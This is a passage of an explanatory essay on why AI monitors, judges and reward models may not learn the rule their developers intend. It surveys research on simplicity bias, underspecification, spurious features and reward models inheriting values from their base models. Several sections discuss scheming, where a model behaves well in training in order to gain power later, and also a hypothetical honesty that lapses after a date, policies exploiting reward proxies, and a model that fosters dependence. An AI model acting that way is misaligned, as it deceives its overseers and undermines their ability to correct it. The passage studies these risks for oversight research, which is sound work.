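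The argument is that a language model could learn a practically unlimited number of functions, but researchers must use a finite number of observations to work out which one it has learned. For any safe function, infinitely many others match it in every case observed so far and differ later. The Scientific American article compares "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. That date has passed, but a later one would work as well. This is Goodman's "grue" with honesty in place of colour. Arvan concludes that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety, and that misalignment is far more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

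Arvan argues that looking inside the model would not settle the matter, because researchers must interpret what they find there by observing how the model behaves, which raises the same difficulty again. This part of the argument draws on a problem from Saul Kripke's 1982 book about Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the problem in detail.

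Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the person has always used "plus" to mean another function, "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The person's earlier sums all fit both functions, but if "plus" meant quus, the answer should have been 5.

The sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition, whereas Hume asked how anyone can know what will happen next. The person may cite any fact about their past behaviour or their mind. A memorised instruction for adding does not help, because its words could have a quus-like meaning too. The person's dispositions do not help either, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and quus can be redefined to differ from addition only for those. Kripke finds no fact that answers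 the sceptic, but he also calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

Kripke's problem is less damaging to oversight than it first seems. Developers need a monitor to give the right verdicts on the transcripts it will be given, and they don't need to know what it "means" by a lie. They can find out its verdict on any transcript by running it. A departure from the intended rule is harmless if it occurs only on inputs longer than any computer could store. The real difficulty is that there are far too many possible transcripts to test, and people may not know the right verdict on some of them.

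Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use Kripke to reach the more modest conclusion that success on any finite set of test cases, even unfamiliar ones, does not establish that a model has learned the general rule. In their example, which is also addition, language models were almost perfectly accurate on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues also examined six ways of giving a model a better bias for this task. Many extended the range of lengths that models could add, some by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

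Barman and colleagues also point to a difference between people and models. Kripke's own solution is that a speaker follows a rule by belonging to a community that corrects mistakes. A model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. A developer who keeps labelling new cases and retraining a judge puts the judge in a position closer to a speaker's, at least where people can tell what the right label is.

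### Would the same argument condemn human judges?

Underdetermination alone can't be a reason to distrust learned judges in particular. If the existence of rival rules that fit the same record made a judge unreliable, no human judge would be reliable either. An auditor's spotless 30-year record fits the rule "be honest" and also the rule "be honest until next Tuesday". The same is true in physics, where every observation that supports the law of gravity also supports a version that stops holding next week. People nevertheless trust some auditors more than others, and engineers rely on physics to build bridges.

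Arvan's proposed remedy has the same weakness. Arvan ends the article by suggesting that people can make AI systems behave adequately only in the way they make each other behave, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But we expect deterrence to work in the future because it has worked before, and anyone who rejects all inferences from past to future behaviour must reject this one too.

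Arvan could reasonably reply that people have better grounds for trusting each other than for trusting a reward model. Humans have similar brains and upbringings, and each person has spent a lifetime watching others in all kinds of situations. Developers have no comparable experience with a reward model trained last month. But this reply concerns how much anyone knows about the biases of learned judges, which more research could change, so it does not support a proof of impossibility.

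The problem is also usually easier than in Arvan's example, where no test before the date can tell the two functions apart. Most rival rules that worry developers differ from the intended rule on cases that exist today. Someone who suspects that a reward model rewards length, for instance, can test it on a short true answer. The problem remains hard when nobody has thought of the rival rule, or when nobody can produce or label a case that would expose it.

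### Does a large number of bad rules make a bad rule likely?

Arvan's claim about probability depends on inferring that the learned rule is probably bad because most of the rules that fit the training data are bad. AI safety researchers call this a counting argument. The best-known example is about scheming, where a model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith reasons that a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. In this sense, more of the high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. Its only claim is that there seem to be many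 ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith roughly estimated a 25% chance of scheming for a somewhat better-than-human model trained with standard methods.

The same argument applies to judges. Four rules fit the training set in the two-feature example, and three of them are not the intended one. Does this mean the judge has a 75% chance of learning a wrong rule?

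Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting in this way would also predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all 992 has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Yet the network did well on problems it had not seen.

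Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data perfectly while doing badly on other data. These networks did little better than chance on a held-out test, and many had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5%. There were bad solutions all around the path that ordinary training took, but it did not end at any of them.

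Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If each rule in the two-feature example counts as one possibility, the intended rule has a probability of 25%. If the possibilities are "learns the intended rule" and "does not", it has a probability of 50%. Neither number depends on the training algorithm, which in that example always produced the same rule for a given scale. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

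In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger replied that one should count networks instead of functions, because many different settings of the weights produce the same simple function. The same is true of computer programs. Suppose we pick a string of 100 bits at random and run it as a program. A rule that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 strings implement it. Each extra bit in the rule halves that number, so short rules get the same advantage as in Solomonoff induction. If we count this way, networks should generalise, because more of them implement a short procedure for addition than a long table of arbitrary answers. A counting argument for bad goals or proxy rules could survive the paper's objection if those goals and rules are also simple.

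That reply is a large concession. Another commenter asked why counting still matters once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet an estimate close to 0.6 is well supported. The number of wrong values doesn't matter when nearly all the probability is near the right one. Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means whatever training tends to produce, calling schemers simple assumes the conclusion. Under any other definition, someone has to show that training tends to produce models that are simple in that sense.

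However, this objection is limited because the network was tested on four-digit addition problems like those in its training set. The finite-class bound would predict its success there if training favours a small set of rules. Barman and colleagues found that models which add well at familiar lengths fail at longer ones. Together, these results suggest that training avoids nearly all of the bad functions, but may still find one that differs from the intended rule beyond the range of the training data. Belrose and Pope cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different, which is evidence that models often still work after moderate changes. Barman and colleagues describe earlier experiments with small networks that fit the same pattern, in which accuracy held up under small changes but dropped sharply under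 large ones.

One experiment raised in the comments supports both sides of the dispute. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned none of them. The danger came from one simple proxy rule, which a developer who knew about it could have removed by changing a few training episodes.

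Belrose and Pope dispute that the difference between an intended rule and a proxy matters much. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, given that the dots around it are usually flies. They argue that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that training has the same task. This standard is reasonable for a judge whose cases stay much the same, but it is less reassuring for a reward model, because the policy being trained has an incentive to produce outputs that satisfy the proxy, whether or not they satisfy the intended rule.

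The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *counting arguments in ai safety* gave the argument's general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". The conclusion therefore depends on whether we have such a reason. For a learned judge, a strong reason would be knowledge of which rules neural networks favour, and how strongly, when several fit the same examples.

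## What do neural networks assume about cases they have not seen?

Neural networks tend to apply the simplest rule that fits their training data, but what counts as simple depends on the network's architecture (how its layers are arranged and what operations they perform) and on the training procedure, including its random choices. For a judge built from a base model, it also depends on the base model's original training (pretraining), which makes some features of a passage much easier to detect than others.

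### Why random weights usually give simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights give the same function, as Hubinger pointed out in reply to Belrose and Pope. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how often each function appears when the weights are random. Their test network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them.

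Some functions appeared over and over in a sample of ten billion random settings, which would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally common. A curve that fits the results closely implies that about one setting in 89 produces the most common function, and the estimated probabilities of the functions span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs.

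There is a mathematical reason why complicated functions can't be common. Someone who knows the network's design and the distribution of the random weights could, in principle, list the functions by probability and give the common ones short codes. A function that appears once in 1,000 settings would need a code of about ten bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. The length K(f) of the shortest description of a function f is therefore at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits, plus a constant c for describing the network itself. Rearranging this gives

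P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

Each extra bit of complexity, K(f), halves the highest probability a function can have. Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues replace it with the function's compressed length and add two constants that depend on the network. The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows simple functions to be rare too, which is why the sampling experiment was needed.

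Each complex function is less likely than a simple one, but there are far more of them. About 1,024 times as many functions have a 40-bit description as a 30-bit one. If each 40-bit function is 1,024 times less likely than each 30-bit function, the two groups are about equally likely overall. With a slightly weaker bias towards simplicity, the 40-bit group would be more likely.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this balance matters after training. They used networks whose bias towards simple functions weakens when the starting weights are drawn from a wider range. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased version on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the weakly biased network made many more errors, even though it still favoured the simplest functions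 over the average one by a factor of about 10^25. A third learner, which picked at random from the 18 quintillion functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance, as the counting result predicts.

The strong bias helped much less when the correct function was complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex functions. The function the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. If large networks behave similarly, a judge will tend to learn too simple a rule when the intended rule is complicated.

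### How the architecture changes the bias

Not all neural networks have this bias towards simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network and measured how complex the resulting functions were. One component that mattered was the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most familiar, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU networks almost always gave simple functions, however many layers they had and however large their weights. Networks with sine waves as activation functions gave much more complex ones when the weights were large. Adding units to each layer made no difference.

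In transformers, the networks behind modern language models, attention layers favour complexity because they multiply activations together. Rescaling activations and adding each layer's input to its output both favour simplicity. To see the net effect, the researchers generated 100-token sequences from copies of GPT-2 with random weights. The sequences were fairly simple and repetitive, and changing the activation function made them more or less so. A language model therefore has some simplicity bias before it is trained.

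Teney and colleagues also showed that the architecture can determine which of two features a network uses. Each training image had a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and the correct answer increased with both the digit and the strength of the colour. Networks with a bias toward low complexity relied on the colour. Those with a moderate bias toward complexity were best at reading the digit, and those with a stronger bias did worse.

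Later work has narrowed the claim that simplicity explains why networks succeed. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the activation function that gave the best results on new data from each task. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU found a function very close to those already in common use. For data in tables, and for predicting a number instead of a category, the algorithm found functions that let the network learn more complex rules, and accuracy rose. In a table, a small change such as moving to the next day of the week can abruptly change the right answer, while similar images usually have the same label. Researchers probably arrived at their standard designs by trial and error on popular tasks, which did not include judging honesty.

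### When a network ignores the better feature

A preference for simple rules can make a network discard useful information. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each of several features was enough on its own to predict the class. The simplest feature needed only one cut-off to separate the two classes, while the others needed four because the classes alternated in five bands.

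The researchers then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to see whether the networks depended on it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex ones at once changed nothing. This was true even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could have learned the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

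The same thing happened with images that each showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle pictures without the digits.

In these experiments, the simple feature was as accurate as the others. Shah and colleagues also tried a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time, alongside complex features that were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their accuracy on new data from the same source was about 95%. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks did not solve the problem, because each had learned the same feature.

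Unlike these networks, the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues analysed tend towards the widest margin. Using all the features would have given the networks a wider margin than using only the simplest. A wide margin gives a judge some protection against small changes to an input. These networks lacked that protection, and a small change to one feature was enough to reverse their classification.

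These datasets were artificial, and it is hard to say what the separate features of an ordinary conversation are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) makes this criticism of earlier work and defines simplicity bias more generally, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. The experiments on artificial datasets show that a network can ignore a perfectly predictive feature in favour of a less predictive one, but not how often this happens in a large pretrained model, where the complex feature may already be easy to detect.

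### What the training procedure and chance contribute

Gradient descent has its own biases, but they may matter less than the architecture, at least for performance on familiar data. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison between ordinary training and drawing random weights until the network fits the training data. To a first approximation, the two methods find any given function equally often. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that switching between versions of gradient descent usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

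Much larger differences can appear on unfamiliar data, even between runs of the same procedure. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 times on the same examples. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

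On held-out data from the training source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to catch those that only compare words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the words matched, while others had learned something about grammar, and this difference was not visible in the held-out scores.

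The runs behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of unfamiliar sentences, and nearly all the variation was in the sixth. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same models, which found that the two types of model lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss, so a model that ends up in the wrong one is unlikely to leave it through a little more training.

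*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The counting result proves that such models always exist, and underspecification is the further claim that training can produce them in practice. The researchers tested this claim by changing details that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The resulting models behaved substantially differently in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

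D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, so the most accurate model on that data would use it, and every training run should have the same fault. With underspecification, the fault may appear in some runs and not others. A developer can therefore look for underspecification by training several copies of a judge and comparing their verdicts on unfamiliar cases, but agreement between the copies does not prove that they are right.

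Larger models are not necessarily more consistent between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a language task. After removing the effect of the limited number of test questions, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning was known to be unstable. Both were tested on familiar data, where one would expect runs to agree most.

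### How pretraining makes some features easier to learn

BERT's failures on swapped sentences are puzzling because BERT represents the relevant grammar. A small classifier can identify who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against relying on matching words, since this shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 10% of the sentence pairs with matching words.

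In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on two things. One is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect the feature from the model's representations. The other is evidence, the share of training examples in which the misleading feature appears without the correct one.

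They measured extractability by the number of bits needed to communicate which examples have the feature, given the model's representations of them. If a classifier learns the feature from a few examples, it can predict the rest, so few bits are needed. A feature can be present in the activations and still be hard to extract by this measure if a classifier needs many examples to learn it.

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea with a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was the presence of a 2. When the correct feature was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the 2 once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the correct feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. That feature took about 1,000 times as many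 bits as the misleading one. They found the same relationship in pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, across 20 datasets of English sentences.

The amount of pretraining matters too. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tests RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. It concludes that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but that this takes far more data than teaching it to represent grammar.

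*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning. In one task, GPT-2 continued film reviews that began with a score. A separate trained model rewarded positive text if the score was above six out of ten and negative text otherwise. During training, high scores always came with the word "review", so GPT-2 could earn the reward by responding to either the score or the word.

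When the correct feature was easier to extract than the misleading one, GPT-2 usually followed it on prompts that separated the two. When the correct feature was harder to extract, GPT-2 needed more counterexamples, from 1% of the training data in one task to 50% in another. The counterexamples contained only the misleading feature, and they helped less on prompts that contained only the correct one. The experiment tested one misleading feature at a time, and the researchers excluded runs in which training failed.

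Similar evidence now comes from much newer models. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that a model had already learned, such as which continent each city is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. For example, the answer for every city in Europe might become "crab", and for every city in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the cities, without explaining the rule, and tested it on the rest. A model trained to answer "crab" for Paris could get Munich right only by using what it had learned about continents before fine-tuning.

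Across 70 kinds of fact and 11 models, the best predictor of success on new cases was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation between probe accuracy and success was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still at least 0.70 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the number of examples and answers. When a model got a new case wrong, its answer tended to match one of the probe's top predictions.

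A judge can therefore contain information about a concept and still fail to use it. A base model may be able to explain flattery, but whether a fine-tuned judge learns to penalise it could depend on how prominently the judge's activations represent the concept. Pretraining data probably influence that prominence. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), measures of how linearly a model represented a fact helped researchers predict how often the fact's terms had appeared in the pretraining text.

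The most direct evidence about monitors comes from *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers trained classifiers on pairs of features that always appeared together. In one case, all the code had Spanish text and all the prose was in English. When they tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

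They repeated this with 37 features and 663 pairings, mostly on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave each feature a single strength, like a chess rating. These strengths correctly predicted which of two features would win in 92.4% of new pairings for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes. For probes, a feature's strength was close to how far it moved the model's average activations. This resembles the truth-and-length example, where increasing the scale of one feature made it count for more.

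Language and odd spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A monitor trained on lies that also share a style could therefore learn the style instead. The result mostly held in a 27-billion-parameter model, although harmfulness was relatively stronger there. A language model wrote most of the test passages. The researcher put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%.

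A feature's strength is also not entirely fixed. A fine-tuned classifier learned to detect mood when the confident passages in its training data were happy and the hedged ones were sad, but it learned to detect confidence when the pairing was reversed. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Do these biases favour human concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given the best-known argument that people and neural networks should share many concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but almost all of its effects on the outside world depend on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that most of the world can be summarised in this way, and that any learner that predicts the world well, whether a person or a neural network, will find roughly the same summaries.

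Some evidence suggests that different neural networks come to treat the same items as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared which items different models treat as similar. More capable image models agreed with each other more, and better language models agreed more with image models, despite having trained on text rather than pictures. But the agreement between language and image models was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper leaves open whether that should count as strong.

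A network that represents the world much as people do would probably not learn "grue", or a version of honesty that expires on a certain date. It could still learn the proxy rules in the experiments above, because they use ordinary human concepts. "Spanish" is as natural a concept as "code", and so is the colour of a band next to a digit. Agreement between models does not protect against these rules either. Shah and colleagues found that networks with quite different architectures relied on the same simple feature, so a small change designed to fool one also fooled the others.

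Simplicity may help a network's abilities more than its values, even if the network has the right concepts. Some AI safety researchers argue on online forums that this is because factual mistakes lead to conflicts that a model can detect. For example, a model might learn to start its answers to logarithm problems with a 2. If it later uses a logarithm to design a bridge, the result will conflict with other calculations, and a capable model can find the error. Another model might learn from training to be kind but also to make people depend on it. The second aim doesn't conflict with physics or logic, so a more capable model has no particular reason to give it up.

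Another part of the argument is that training rewards reasoning more reliably than good values. Skill at reasoning helps with nearly every task, so even a badly designed task tends to teach some of it. Good values raise the score only if the people who design the training measure them accurately, and a rater who prefers agreeable answers will reward agreeableness. A model that valued whatever its developers intended could correct itself by that standard, but developers would first have to train that aim into the model, and they would have the same difficulty measuring it.

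This argument rests on examples, not on an experiment comparing the two kinds of generalisation. It is also about systems that pursue goals, while most judges only give verdicts, but the part about feedback still applies to them. A better base model gives a monitor more knowledge of chemistry and lets it recognise more languages. But if the monitor has learned to flag rudeness instead of dishonesty, that knowledge will not reveal the mistake. Someone has to show it a polite lie labelled as dishonest.

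## Why do reward models trained on the same preferences disagree?

Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can still rank new responses differently. Besides the dataset, developers choose a base model and a formula that turns its internal numbers into a score. Researchers have varied the base model and the formula separately while keeping the preference data the same, and each change affected how the reward models evaluated unfamiliar responses.

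### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers used exhaustive token search, a method that Brian Christian and others introduced in 2025. They take a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its fixed vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all possible one-token answers, so the researchers cannot miss the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, as they might if they sampled only a few responses.

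The 2025 work included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the model built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". Across ten public reward models, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

To measure the difference in values, Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing in the world, in various wordings, and half asked for the worst. The researchers then checked where each model ranked words from a list that psychologists had compiled and tested. The list covers "agency", or pursuing one's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and "communion", or relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

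When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. The groups still overlap a lot at that size: if two bell-shaped distributions are 0.4 standard deviations apart, a random score from the higher one beats a random score from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer at the top of the rankings. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

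When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This is good evidence that the models differ in something like values, since a model that gave high scores to the word "love" regardless of the question would rank it highly as an answer to both. The same check gave weaker results for a second word list, about moral concerns. The differences for words about care reversed as expected, but those for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction for both kinds of question, so they may reflect a preference for certain words more than a moral outlook.

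The ten models differ in developer, training data and size, so they are not a controlled comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the base models, before preference training. They recorded the probability that one small Gemma model and one small Llama model assigned to each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

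They also searched the shared vocabulary for the tokens on which the two families differ most, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished the small Llama model from the small Gemma one. At the opposite end of the list, "Love" ranked second, behind a formatting token. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap usually grew with model size. The models ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters.

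### How much preference data removes the difference?

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama (three billion parameters) and Gemma (two billion), using the same preference pairs, loss and training settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed with training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

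The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and about 100,000 were enough to remove most of it. The source of the data made little difference. A plausible explanation is that few ordinary preference pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the base model's ordering persists until training includes enough that do.

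A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, did not follow this pattern. Reward models built on Qwen preferred communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. The gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow in the run with 77,000 pairs, and it remained with 106,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those researchers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

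The controlled runs used only three small base models and one pair of values, and differences in other values might need more data to remove. The one-word answers tested are also much shorter than what a reward model normally scores. The 2025 work found similar results when it searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, but it does not show how much the bias affects the score of a full-page response.

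Since the data and training settings were the same, the difference in these runs must come from the base models. Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, architecture and vocabulary, so this experiment cannot isolate which of these is responsible. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word when they build a standard reward model, so the preference must persist in the rest of the network, but Christian and colleagues do not know how.

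The lean towards agency or communion recurs across versions and sizes of the same model family, unlike the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied, where changing the random seed was enough to alter a model's behaviour. If a developer trained ten copies of a judge on Llama, their verdicts would probably agree because all ten would have inherited the same lean. To expose it, the developer would need to train at least one copy on a different base model.

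### Inherited skills and self-preference

Reward models inherit abilities as well as values from their base models. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with various base models, datasets and settings, and tested them on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the task was to pick the one good response out of four. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the preference data. Reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is itself strong at mathematics, did better than those built on Llama models ten times as large. In other areas, the data mattered too. One dataset helped most with safety and spotting off-topic answers, and another with factual accuracy.

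Malik and colleagues also compared reward models built on versions of the same pretrained Llama that had received different further training. The reward models built on Meta's own instruction-following version scored highest. Some of what a reward model inherits from its base model therefore comes from training done between pretraining and preference training.

If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same language model, the reward model might also score the policy's natural style higher, even when that style is no better. But when Malik and colleagues trained policies with a reward model of a different lineage, the policies often ended up considerably worse.

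Studies of prompted language models give mixed evidence of such favouritism. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 language models that judged responses from written instructions, with no preference training for the task. Eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three showed almost no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable tendency for models to score their own writing higher. It cites other studies in which judges favoured text from their own family by 3 to 12 points, but its own data cover models from only two companies and can neither confirm nor rule out an effect of that size. It also cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Because a model usually finds its own text predictable, an apparent preference for its own work could be a preference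 for predictable text.

### Two formulas for a reward

The other controlled comparison keeps the base model and the data the same and changes only the formula for the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types. The explicit reward model is the kind InstructGPT used. It takes the base model's final activations for a prompt x and response y, written h(x, y), multiplies each activation by a learned weight, and adds up the products:

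explicit reward: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where u is the list of weights. The implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score depends on how much likelier training has made the response:

implicit reward: r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π is the language model after training, π₀ is the same model before training, and β is a fixed positive number.

The implicit formula comes from the goal that Ouyang and colleagues gave their policy, which was to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that does this perfectly has the probabilities

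π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. Any language model therefore defines a reward model, relative to the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, puts this implicit reward into the usual pairwise loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model. The trained policy can also serve as a judge.

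In theory, explicit and implicit reward models should be equivalent. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training both types on each of three preference datasets, using three base models with two to seven billion parameters. On test data from the same source as the training data, the two types performed about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was three percentage points lower on average and seven points lower in the worst case.

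For example, when the researchers trained a small Gemma model on human judgments of conversations with an AI assistant, the explicit and implicit versions both scored 70.8% on new examples of the same kind. On the other datasets, the explicit version averaged 64.1% and the implicit version 59.7%. After training on a different set of chatbot conversations, however, the implicit version scored about one point higher on two of the five unfamiliar datasets.

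### What one training step does to an unseen response

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how training on one example changes the score of a response that is not in the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training changes only the final layer.

For an explicit reward model, let h⁺ and h⁻ be the activations for the preferred and rejected responses. The loss on this pair is

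−log σ(u · h⁺ − u · h⁻).

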